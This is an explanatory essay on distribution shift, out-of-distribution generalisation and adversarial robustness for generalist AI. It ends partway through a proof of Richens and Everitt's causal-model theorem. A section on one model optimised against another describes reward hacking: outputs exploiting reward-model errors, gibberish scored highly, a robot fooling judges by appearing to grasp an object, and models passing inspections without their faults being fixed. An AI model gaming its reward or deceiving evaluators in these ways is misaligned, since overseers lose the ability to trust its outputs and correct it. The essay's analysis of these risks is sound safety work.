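# Out-of-distribution generalisation, distribution shift and adversarial robustness as prerequisites for generalist AI

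## What do distribution shift, out-of-distribution generalisation and adversarial robustness mean?

In machine learning, developers build a system from examples instead of hand-written rules. They collect inputs labelled with the right answers, adjust the system until its answers match, and then use it on unlabelled inputs. Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the training examples and the data the system receives in use. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well despite such a difference. Adversarial robustness means performing well when somebody chooses or alters the inputs to make the system fail.

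### Training, testing and the identical-distribution assumption

Suppose a developer wants a system, written $f$, that maps an input $x$ (a chest X-ray, say) to an answer $y$ (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The training distribution $P$ is the probability distribution from which the training examples come, and a loss function $\ell$ sets a penalty for each wrong answer. The developer cares about the *risk*, which is the expected loss over everything $P$ could produce:

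$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the whole population of X-rays. Ordinary training minimises a stand-in, the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the procedure empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A low training error is weak evidence that a system will do well on new data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a system could memorise every training example, score perfectly on them and still have to guess on anything new. Developers therefore measure the error on a test set of examples not used in training. The gap between this measured error and the true error over $P$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. About 10,000 test examples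 are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, or about 15,000 under a stricter bound that holds for finite samples.

Fitting a model on one sample and checking it on another both rely on the assumption that all examples, in training, testing and later use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) calls this the most fundamental assumption in machine learning and says that it often fails in practice.

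When the assumption fails, the test score still measures the error over $P$ quite precisely, but that is no longer the error the developer needs to know. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game-rendering engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learnt that texture. A larger test set from the engine would have made the score more precise without revealing the problem.

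No method can cope with every possible change. In the textbook's extreme example, the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but the labels are swapped, so every "cat" now counts as a dog and every "dog" as a cat. No system could detect this from the pictures alone. Designing a system to survive a shift therefore requires an assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one, and much of the field's vocabulary names such assumptions.

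### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory offers two ways of splitting the joint distribution of inputs and answers:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift changes $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, but leaves $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged, so each input keeps the same correct answer. (In statistics, a covariate is an input variable.) Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images but must fly at night. Label shift changes $P(y)$, how common each answer is, but leaves $P(x \mid y)$ unchanged. Their example is a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, because the meaning of the labels or the process that generates the data has changed. For instance, the words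 Americans use for soft drinks vary by region, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness vary over time.

These categories overlap. Under label shift, $P(y \mid x)$ usually changes too, by Bayes' rule, even though diseases keep the same symptoms and words keep the same meanings. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a cough, which is ordinarily weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise sharply. A developer who assumed covariate shift would hold that probability fixed and miss the rise. The direction of cause and effect is a reasonable guide to which assumption fits. Label shift suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, while covariate shift suits cases in which the input causes the answer.

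A short calculation shows how much damage a label shift can do. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it comes back positive for 90% of the sick) and 90% specificity (it comes back negative for 90% of the healthy). If a share $\pi$ of the people tested have the disease, the probability that a positive result is right is

$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

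Among 1,000 people in a specialist ward where half are sick, the test detects 450 of the 500 sick people and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy people, so 90% of its positive results are correct. Among 1,000 people in a general screening programme where 1% are sick, it detects 9 of the 10 sick people and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy people, so 9 of its 108 positive results are correct, or about 8%.

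The test correctly classifies 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy in both places. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this in a short lemma, which shows that if $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, so do the error rates of any fixed predictor conditional on the true answer. Because the test is equally accurate for the sick and the healthy, its overall accuracy also stays at 90% whatever their proportions. A developer who watched only accuracy would therefore notice no change, even though eleven in twelve of the people with a positive result were healthy.

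This is also one of the easier shifts to correct. In the screening programme, 10.8% of results are positive. That share must equal $0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)$, so the clinic can solve for $\pi$ and recover the 1% prevalence without confirming any new diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues build their estimator on this equation, replacing the two rates with a matrix of error rates so that it works for any number of classes. Once the clinic knows the prevalence, it can correct the predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule, and, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes, it needs no new biomarker. Both steps assume that sick patients have the same symptoms as before. If a new strain produced different symptoms, the equation could give a wrong prevalence without any sign of the error.

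### New environments, and the features that fail in them

Real shifts often occur between places, machines or groups of people. An *environment*, or domain, is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets of natural shifts, meaning shifts that nobody designed to cause errors. They model the data as a mixture of environments, each with its own distribution $P_d$. Their tumour images come from five hospitals and their wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps.

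The difficulty of handling a new environment depends partly on what the developer knows about it beforehand. In *domain adaptation*, the developer has some data from the new environment, usually inputs without answers. The screening programme above did this when it used its own rate of positive results. Similarly, a developer can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by the ratio of its probability in the new environment to its probability in the old one, then training on the weighted examples. The ratio is infinite for inputs that the old environment could never have produced, so weighting cannot turn a collection of daytime images into night-time ones.

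In *domain generalisation*, the developer has no data from the new environment. For example, a system trained on data from five hospitals has to work in a sixth. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from *subpopulation shift*, where every environment appears in training but the proportions change, and the aim is usually to do well on the group for which the system performs worst. Average accuracy is not enough for that aim because it can hide large differences between groups. In an illustration of their satellite land-use task, a model reaches 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa.

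Systems often fail in new environments because of the features they have learned to rely on. A *core feature* determines the right answer, while a *spurious feature* only correlates with it in the training data. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns to recognise cooking equipment partly from the image background, since such equipment usually appears in kitchens. The shape of a pan is a core feature, and the kitchen behind it is a spurious one. If somebody leaves the pan on a sofa, the robot may not recognise it.

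ERM does not prevent this, because both kinds of feature lower the average training error. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company collected blood from patients and, as healthy controls, from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, so its accuracy would have been almost no evidence that it could detect the disease.

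Spurious features can make a system fail in two ways, a distinction that *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts from earlier work. Under *diversity shift*, the spurious feature takes values that never appeared in training, as when a pan is on a beach and training contained no beaches. Under *correlation shift*, the values are familiar but their link with the answer has changed, as when a pan is on a sofa and training contained many sofas but none with pans on them. The distinction matters for later experiments because methods that do well on one shift have tended to do poorly on the other.

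### Adversarial examples and threat models

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered or chosen to make a system fail, so the new data depend on the system's own weaknesses. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two kinds for a classifier $C$ and an input whose true label is $y$. An untargeted adversarial example is any input $x^{adv}$ for which $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted one must produce a specific wrong label $y^{*}$ chosen by the attacker, so that $C(x^{adv}) = y^{*}$. Attackers commonly find such inputs by using optimisation to search for the permitted change that raises the loss most.

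A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and is permitted to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a claim of robustness without one is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and no classifier is robust to that. Research on images therefore often limits the attacker to adding a perturbation $\delta$ of bounded size, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. With $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This limit is mathematically convenient, but a real attacker with a sticker or a well-phrased request has no reason to respect it. Percentages measured under different threat models are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates for a hidden trigger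 and for a disruptive patch stuck onto a scene measure different risks.

Attackers can also corrupt the data used to train a system. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this poisoning and distinguishes it from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates inputs to a finished system. A poisoned system may contain a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Adversarial robustness, as defined above, concerns only evasion.

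Natural shift and attack are sometimes hard to tell apart in practice. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon all of them wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. They aren't trying to sabotage the model, but their response to its use shifts the distribution and makes its predictions less accurate. Spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter are closer to a deliberate attack.

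### Worst-case risk

One formula covers all these goals. Choose a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, usually around the training distribution $P$, and judge a system by the member of the set on which it does worst:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Training for the worst case means looking for the $f$ that minimises this maximum. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes this type of min-max problem as the typical formulation of OOD generalisation.

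Judging systems by worst-case risk instead of average risk can reverse their ranking. Suppose 90% of the training data come from hospital A and 10% from hospital B. One system is right on 95% of cases at A and 60% at B, which averages 91.5%. A second is right on 88% at A and 80% at B, which averages 87.2%. ERM selects the first system because its average is higher. The second has the lower worst-case risk, because its error rate at B is 20%, compared with 40% for the first.

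The goals differ in what $\mathcal{U}$ contains. For a list of named environments, $\mathcal{U} = \{P_1, \dots, P_k\}$, and the worst-case risk is the highest risk in any of them. Adding every mixture of those environments does not change the worst-case risk, because the risk on a mixture is never higher than the risk on its worst component.

When nobody can list the plausible natural changes, researchers often consider all distributions within some distance of $P$. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) gives the Wasserstein distance as one option, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how large such a set should be. A small radius may exclude the next hospital's distribution, while a very large one includes distributions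 that no hospital would produce, and the system loses accuracy by guarding against them.

For an attacker, $\mathcal{U}$ holds whatever the threat model allows. With the perturbation budget from above, the attacker picks the worst change separately for each input, and the maximum moves inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

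A set that contains only $P$ gives the ordinary risk. A set that contains every distribution includes some in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, so no model can do well on all of them. Every meaningful claim of robustness uses a set between these extremes, and how informative the claim is depends on that set. Success on one set also doesn't imply success on another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand artificial image corruptions but lose accuracy when tested on a different dataset.

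The formula also helps to distinguish shift from failure. *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa* (2022) treats any test distribution unseen in training as out-of-distribution, but such a shift need not harm performance. Koh and colleagues examined several real datasets, including street scenes from different locations for autonomous driving, in which the distribution shifted but performance did not appreciably drop, and they left these out of their benchmark. Sinha and colleagues observe that a model can also fail on a rare input without any shift, because its finite training set contained too few similar cases. They also report that the field has no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data, so readers learn little from the claim that a system "fails out of distribution" unless the author names the distributions.

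### What counts as new for a generalist system

A *generalist system* is a single trained system that performs many kinds of task, including tasks and settings it was not specifically trained for. Today's candidates are mostly foundation models, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as models trained on a broad mixture of data sources and then adapted or prompted for particular uses.

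Such a system can face a new input, a new environment or a new task. Take one that reads tissue slides for tumours. A slide from a new patient at a familiar hospital is a new *input*, and an ordinary test set measures how well the system handles it. A slide from a hospital with different scanners comes from a new *environment*, where the distribution changes but the question stays the same. A request to explain the result to the patient in plain language is a new *task*, with a different kind of output and a different standard for judging it. Most of the definitions above concern new environments and hold the task fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that for language models the target distribution includes inputs, goals, ways of interacting and even a benchmark's scoring rule.

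The idea of a single training distribution also fits these models poorly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers train them in stages, first on a vast general corpus, then on examples of instructions and responses, then on people's preferences between answers. An input can be familiar from one stage but not from another. A programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of text in the general corpus but nothing in the instruction data, so the model knows the material but still fails to do what the user asked. Training on more instruction examples might fix that failure, but training on more facts would not. Developers also often do not disclose the general corpus, so outsiders cannot check whether a given input is new. *OODBench* (2026) describes a related problem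 with models that combine images and text, where training on open-world data makes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution ill-defined.

Wang and colleagues go further, concluding that if nobody can list or bound the shifts a system will meet, no set $\mathcal{U}$ fixed at design time can cover them. This seems right as a point about guarantees, and it follows almost directly from their definition of an open-ended setting. A model may still do well on many shifts outside the set, but developers cannot promise this in advance and have to keep measuring after release. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares this work to monitoring a dynamical system.

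## Why would a generalist system need them?

In use, a generalist system would face combinations of circumstances that were missing from its training data. Its actions would change its later inputs. People and other systems would adapt to it, and some would look for its weaknesses. If all of this is true, a high average score on familiar data does not guarantee good performance in use. Several groups of researchers have made similar arguments, but they don't all mean the same thing by "necessary".

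### New combinations of familiar things

Suppose a household robot's situation depends on twenty factors, such as the room, the lighting, the object it has to move and the person giving the instruction, each with ten possible values. That makes $10^{20}$ possible situations. A billion training episodes, each in a different situation, would cover one in every hundred billion of them.

The robot might still succeed in some of the others. If the factors vary independently, a billion episodes contain any given pair of values about ten million times and any combination of eight values about ten times. A given combination of twelve would probably never appear. So a robot that had learnt how the factors matter alone or in small groups could work out what to do in a situation it had never met. Coverage becomes a serious problem when the right action depends on many factors at once, or when the system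 has learnt whole situations instead of their parts.

In *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed OOD generalisation among the things deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) still needed to reach human-level AI. He used BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where an agent follows instructions in a small artificial language. The language has four kinds of object, six colours and a few phrases such as "behind you". Its grammar allows 59,360 single commands. Joining two commands with "and" gives about 3.5 billion more, and ordering two of the resulting sentences with "then" or "after" gives about $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ instructions. Nobody could train an agent on more than a tiny fraction of these, but a person who knows the few dozen words can understand any of them.

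Linguists call this ability *systematic generalisation*, which means working out a new combination from the meanings of its parts. Bengio reported tests of it called CLOSURE, which ask questions about pictures of simple shapes. The training questions included comparisons between objects and phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube", but no question combined the two. Two neural networks trained directly on questions and answers struggled on six of the seven tests. Those networks are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a model can handle the parts of a question and still fail when they are combined.

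Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, write that some combinations have zero probability under the training distribution, so even an infinite sample from it would not contain them. People cope with such cases fairly often, for example when they follow a science-fiction story about events that could never happen.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and disagree elsewhere. Which of these a model learns, and therefore what it does with a new combination, depends on its *inductive biases*, the preferences that come from its architecture and training procedure. Bengio (2021), in *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, proposed replacing the i.i.d. assumption with the assumption that changes in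 distribution come from an intervention on a few causes, which leaves the world's other mechanisms unchanged.

### Actions, reactions and attacks

An agent's actions often affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. Goyal and Bengio say that an agent's data keep changing because the agent alters its surroundings, other agents alter them too, and exploration takes it to new places. UK AISI notes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward and its data shift as its policy (its rule for choosing actions) improves. For instance, a warehouse robot that becomes good at clearing the easy shelves will soon face mostly difficult ones.

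Other systems' reactions can make these changes much larger. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and created a feedback loop. About a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. Testing one trading program on historical prices could not have revealed this, because historical prices do not respond to the program's trades. The 2026 research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, raises a similar concern that small failures might spread through networks of AI agents even though no agent was trying to cause them.

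Average performance is an even poorer guide when someone is attacking the system. A system that fails on one request in a million has about a 99% chance of a perfect score on a test set of 10,000 requests. But an attacker who finds one failing request can make the system fail every time by sending it again. Attackers also have a reason to send requests unlike the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that malicious users have an incentive to try new kinds of misuse because familiar kinds are much easier to identify and prevent.

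Learning theory gives little protection against adversarial inputs. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all formal theories of generalisation offer probabilistic guarantees rather than guarantees for every input. A guarantee such as "correct with 99.99% probability" assumes that the input is random, and an attacker who chooses the input violates that assumption.

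### From single steps to whole tasks

Small error rates matter more to an agent than to a classifier because an agent's tasks can be long. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent and the agent cannot repair them, it completes the task with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, an agent with 99% reliability per step has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of completing it. At 95% reliability, the chance is about 0.6%. A shift that lowered accuracy from 99% to 95% would look small on a benchmark of single answers but would cut the number of completed tasks by a factor of about sixty. To complete nine tasks in ten, the agent could make only one error in about 950 steps.

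Both assumptions strongly affect the result. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, its success rate is about 90% at the higher reliability and 61% at the lower one, so the same shift does far less damage. Errors may also cluster. If they all fell on the same 1% of tasks, the other 99% would have none. But an unrepaired mistake can put an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training, where further mistakes are more likely. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it shows how sensitive long tasks are to small losses of reliability and why recovering from errors is so valuable.

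### One model optimised against another

Robustness to attack may matter even if no human attacker ever appears. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, makes this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It concerns developers' use of one model to train another. To teach a chatbot to give good answers, for example, developers often collect people's judgements of sample answers, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. FAR.AI calls the chatbot the main system and the reward model a helper.

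The reward model's score for an answer $a$ is the answer's true quality $r(a)$ plus some error $e(a)$:

$$\hat{r}(a) = r(a) + e(a)$$

Training can raise a system's score from a reward model by finding better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates. Both kinds of answer are reinforced through the same score, so training strengthens whichever is easier to find.

Suppose the reward model scores 9,999 in every 10,000 answers correctly and scores the remaining one above every good answer. It is almost perfect at judging randomly chosen answers. Now suppose the developer samples many answers from the chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score. With 100 samples, that answer is an overrated one about 1% of the time. With 10,000 samples this rises to 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Real training methods adjust the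 main system towards whatever scored well, so they may find the errors much sooner than blind sampling does.

As FAR.AI points out, the "adversary" may simply be the ordinary optimisation procedure that adjusts the model, so the main system need not be trying to deceive anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the central point two years earlier, when they compared errors in a learned reward function to adversarial examples and called for reward functions that are robust to them.

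FAR.AI extended the point to other ways of aligning AI systems, or making them pursue their developers' intended goals. It judged the danger by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. It subjectively rated the risk as high when the helper's output is the training signal, as with reward models and AI systems that help people judge difficult work. It rated the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system is only trying to match human examples, but expected that method to stop improving at about human performance. It gave the same rating to tools that only inspect a finished model. Even these tools can influence training, because a developer whose expensive model fails an inspection will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon the model. Each new attempt is another chance to pass the inspection without fixing the fault.

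FAR.AI notes that reward models for language models have given high scores to gibberish, and that developers add a penalty to keep the main system from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. It also cites a training process in which a robot fooled human judges by appearing to grasp an object. These cases show that optimisation finds errors in helpers. They are weaker evidence that the errors will survive correction, since developers can retrain a reward model once they notice the gibberish. FAR.AI worries about exploits that work faster than people can correct them, or that people cannot recognise at all.

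### Prerequisites for capability, reliability and safe deployment

A property is a prerequisite for *capability* if a system could not do the relevant tasks without it. It is a prerequisite for *reliability* if a system without it could do the tasks, but not consistently enough for people to rely on it. It is a prerequisite for *safe deployment* if releasing a system without it would carry an unacceptable risk of harm, including harm that someone causes deliberately.

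Bengio argues only that OOD generalisation is a prerequisite in the capability sense. This is nearly true by definition, since a system that could not cope with unfamiliar settings would not count as generalist. Theorists have also tried to prove what such a system must have learnt about its environment. Bengio's further claim, that deep learning as it stood would not provide this generalisation, is the controversial one. His argument does not depend on resistance to attackers. Goyal and Bengio mention adversarial examples briefly, as one more sign of how far machine learning was from human flexibility.

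In the abstract of her talk *Towards General and Robust Deep Learning at Scale*, Irina Rish, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, described AI systems as narrow and fragile. They could not keep learning new tasks without "catastrophically forgetting" old ones, and they were not robust to disturbances in their surroundings. She called that robustness necessary for successful deployment in real life, which is a claim about reliability. The programme of her laboratory, the CERC in Autonomous AI Lab, leans more towards capability. It aims at more general, human-like intelligence "by making AI more flexible, robust and broad". According to the lab's page, its recent work includes adaptation to changing data and defences for AI agents that encounter malicious instructions.

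Hendrycks and colleagues treat reliability as a condition for safety, but do not claim that capability depends on it. They argue that systems in open, high-stakes settings must withstand rare events, and that they must do so better than humans, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people handle such events. In a commentary on the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks wrote that safety is hard to achieve without high reliability, and that researchers might not have achieved high reliability even by the time systems are superhuman in important respects. This concern assumes that systems can become highly capable before they become reliable.

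UK AISI is concerned with safe deployment. Its agenda overstates the need for robustness guarantees when it calls them "our only line of defence" for models that operate in open environments or deal with malicious users, since it also suggests limiting the damage from errors or letting a model decline risky questions. Its point about high stakes is more persuasive. Some proposed training methods come with a proof that the model will be honest in all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, up to 1,000 of every ten million decisions could still be dishonest. That may be tolerable for film recommendations but not for drug doses, and the proof does not limit how harmful each dishonest decision may be.

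Schmidt Sciences also considers these properties necessary for safe deployment. According to its agenda, current alignment methods improve models' behaviour on familiar inputs, but often through superficial changes that fail in new or adversarial situations. Schmidt Sciences calls for behaviour that generalises predictably as well as reliably. Predictability is useful even when a system is unreliable, because developers who know that a drone's vision fails in the dark can keep it on the ground at night.

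FAR.AI's researchers write mainly about helper systems, but they accept that an aligned main system with exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous. They also gave their own rough probabilities for when the field would solve adversarial robustness, which they defined as making systems that nobody can practically exploit to cause a catastrophe. They put 20% on this happening before transformative AI, 45% on afterwards and 35% on never. They therefore thought it 80% likely that transformative AI would arrive with the problem unsolved, so they could not also have believed that robustness was a prerequisite for capability.

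### Could enough data bring everything into distribution?

A sceptic might argue that developers can widen the training distribution until almost nothing falls outside it. Goyal and Bengio partly agree, noting that developers can write a nearly perfect simulator for chess and Go and generate unlimited data. They also describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise" and accept that the advantage of these biases may shrink on very large datasets.

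Goyal and Bengio reply that the real world has no such simulator, and that even infinite data from the training distribution would lack some combinations. The second point assumes a fixed training distribution, but a developer who learns that a combination is missing can collect examples of it. The point therefore shows that more of the same data is not enough, but it doesn't show that more varied data would fail. Their considered position is milder. They hold that larger and more diverse datasets are "important but insufficient" without good inductive biases. Existing architectures already have some inductive biases, so experiments on models trained at scale are needed to tell whether those are good enough.

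In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that deep learning had fundamental deficiencies that scaling alone could not overcome. At the time, the leading example of scale was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and they described deep learning for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning as still in its infancy. Their view is a forecast from that period and does not establish what later models can do.

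Driving better illustrates why the difficulty might persist. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that petabytes of driving data had not made vehicles robust to rare road situations. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. More data covers some of these cases, but the ones that remain are rarer and so more expensive to collect. Whether they matter depends on the use, and in driving a mistake about a stop sign can kill someone.

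More data also helps less with people's reactions to a system and with attackers. Data from before a system's release cannot include people's reactions to it, though developers can collect those later and retrain the system. Attackers are a harder problem, because they search for whatever failures remain. Suppose more training reduces a system's failures from one request in a million to one in a hundred million. Ordinary users would see a hundredth as many failures. An attacker testing requests at random would need about a hundred times as many attempts, but he would still need to succeed only once, and a clever attacker would target requests that are more likely to cause failures.

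### Useful systems with known weaknesses

Another objection is that people already find general-purpose AI systems useful, even though researchers know how to make them fail. If robustness were a prerequisite, this should not be possible.

The objection succeeds against the claim that capability requires adversarial robustness. KataGo, a narrower system, also shows that great skill can coexist with a serious weakness. It plays Go at a superhuman level, yet FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. The objection does not refute Bengio's claim about OOD generalisation, because a system that is useful in new settings must already have some of it. But it does suggest that the requirement is a matter of degree, and that a system can be useful long before it generalises as well as a person does.

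How reliable a generalist system needs to be depends on how people use it. If the user can check the result and start again, the agent that completes a 100-step task 37% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If a shift lowered the reliability of each step to 95%, that chance would fall to 3%. A fairly unreliable system can therefore be useful to a programmer who tests its code and discards what fails. It is much less useful for making payments or giving medicine, where a mistake may be impossible to undo and the user may not discover it in time.

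Everyday usefulness does not establish that deployment is safe either. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to make systems partly robust, but little incentive to prepare them for events outside past experience. Years of satisfied customers are good evidence of how a system handles ordinary requests, but poor evidence of how it would handle a once-in-a-decade event or an attack that nobody has yet had enough reason to attempt.

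## Must a system that adapts to new environments have learnt how the world works?

Bengio's claim that a generalist system must cope with unfamiliar settings leaves open what the system must know to do so. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. But many trained agents adapt to a fair range of tasks without a built-in causal model, so other inductive biases may be enough.

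Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learnt a causal model of the process that generates its data. Their result is more substantial than the "good regulator theorem" (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which people often cite as proof that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. The older theorem proves much less than that, because even a rule that takes the same action in every state can count as a "model".

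### Causal graphs, interventions and regret

A small example, adapted from Richens and Everitt, illustrates the claim. Suppose a doctor's patients may have an infection ($X = 1$), inflammation ($Y = 1$), both or neither. Half of them have the infection. Inflammation affects 80% of the infected patients and 20% of the others. The doctor cannot observe either condition, and her only decision is whether to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug.

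A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no loops. Here infection causes inflammation, so the graph is $X \to Y$. A causal model consists of the graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

Hospital records could not show whether infection causes inflammation or the reverse. They would show 40% of patients with both conditions, 40% with neither, 10% with only infection and 10% with only inflammation. The records would look the same if inflammation caused infection at the same rates.

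The difference appears only under an *intervention*, which is a change to a variable from outside the system. Let $\text{do}(X=0)$ stand for a vaccine that prevents every infection. The vaccine cuts the share of inflamed patients from 50% to 20% if infection causes inflammation, but leaves it at 50% if inflammation causes infection.

The doctor's best decision depends on which of these is true. Suppose the drug is worth $+2$ to an inflamed patient and $-1$ to anyone else, because of its side effects, while prescribing nothing is worth 0. If a share $p$ of patients are inflamed, the drug's expected utility is

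$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

so the doctor should prescribe it when $p$ is above one third. On an ordinary ward this gives $+0.5$ per patient. On a vaccinated ward it gives $-0.4$, so she should stop.

*Regret* is the gap between the expected utility of the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, and that of the agent's own policy, $\pi$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

A doctor who had the direction of causation backwards would keep prescribing on the vaccinated ward, with a regret of 0.4 per patient. Regret measures adaptation more fairly than raw results do, because it doesn't penalise an agent for working in an environment where even the best policy does badly.

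### From good decisions to a causal model

The shifts in the theorems are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's current value. The rule might fix the value, add a constant to it or flip it from 0 to 1. The theorems also use mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with some probability. Richens and Everitt leave out broader interventions because specifying some of them requires knowing the graph. For instance, if inflammation already depends on infection, making infection depend on inflammation would create a loop.

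The first theorem concerns agents that act optimally. Suppose an outsider knows an agent's utility function, the variables in its environment, and the optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments that meet two conditions (explained below), the outsider can then work out the causal graph and all its probabilities. The graph covers every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. Since the outsider learns about the causal structure only from the policies, the policies must contain that information, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

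Real agents are not perfect, so the second theorem allows some regret. If the agent's regret stays below $\delta$ under every shift in the set, the outsider can recover an approximate model in which each probability is off by at most $\gamma(\delta)$. This bound is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. Like worst-case risk, the condition depends on the worst shift in the set, but it measures regret instead of loss.

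The third theorem is the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can compute the best policy for any known shift, and small errors in the model's probabilities cause proportionally small regret. The model also works for any other objective that depends on the same variables. A hospital that wanted to minimise its drug bill could use the doctor's model without collecting new data. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this might explain why systems trained on many environments acquire skills they weren't trained for.

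### How decisions reveal probabilities

The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a share $q$ of the patients on a ward have had the vaccine, and the rest have met an irritant that inflames everybody, $\text{do}(Y=1)$. The drug is worth $-0.4$ on average to the vaccinated patients and $+2$ to the others, so its expected utility on the whole ward is

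$$-0.4\,q + 2\,(1-q) = 2 - 2.4\,q$$

A perfect doctor prescribes the drug until $q$ reaches $5/6$ and then stops.

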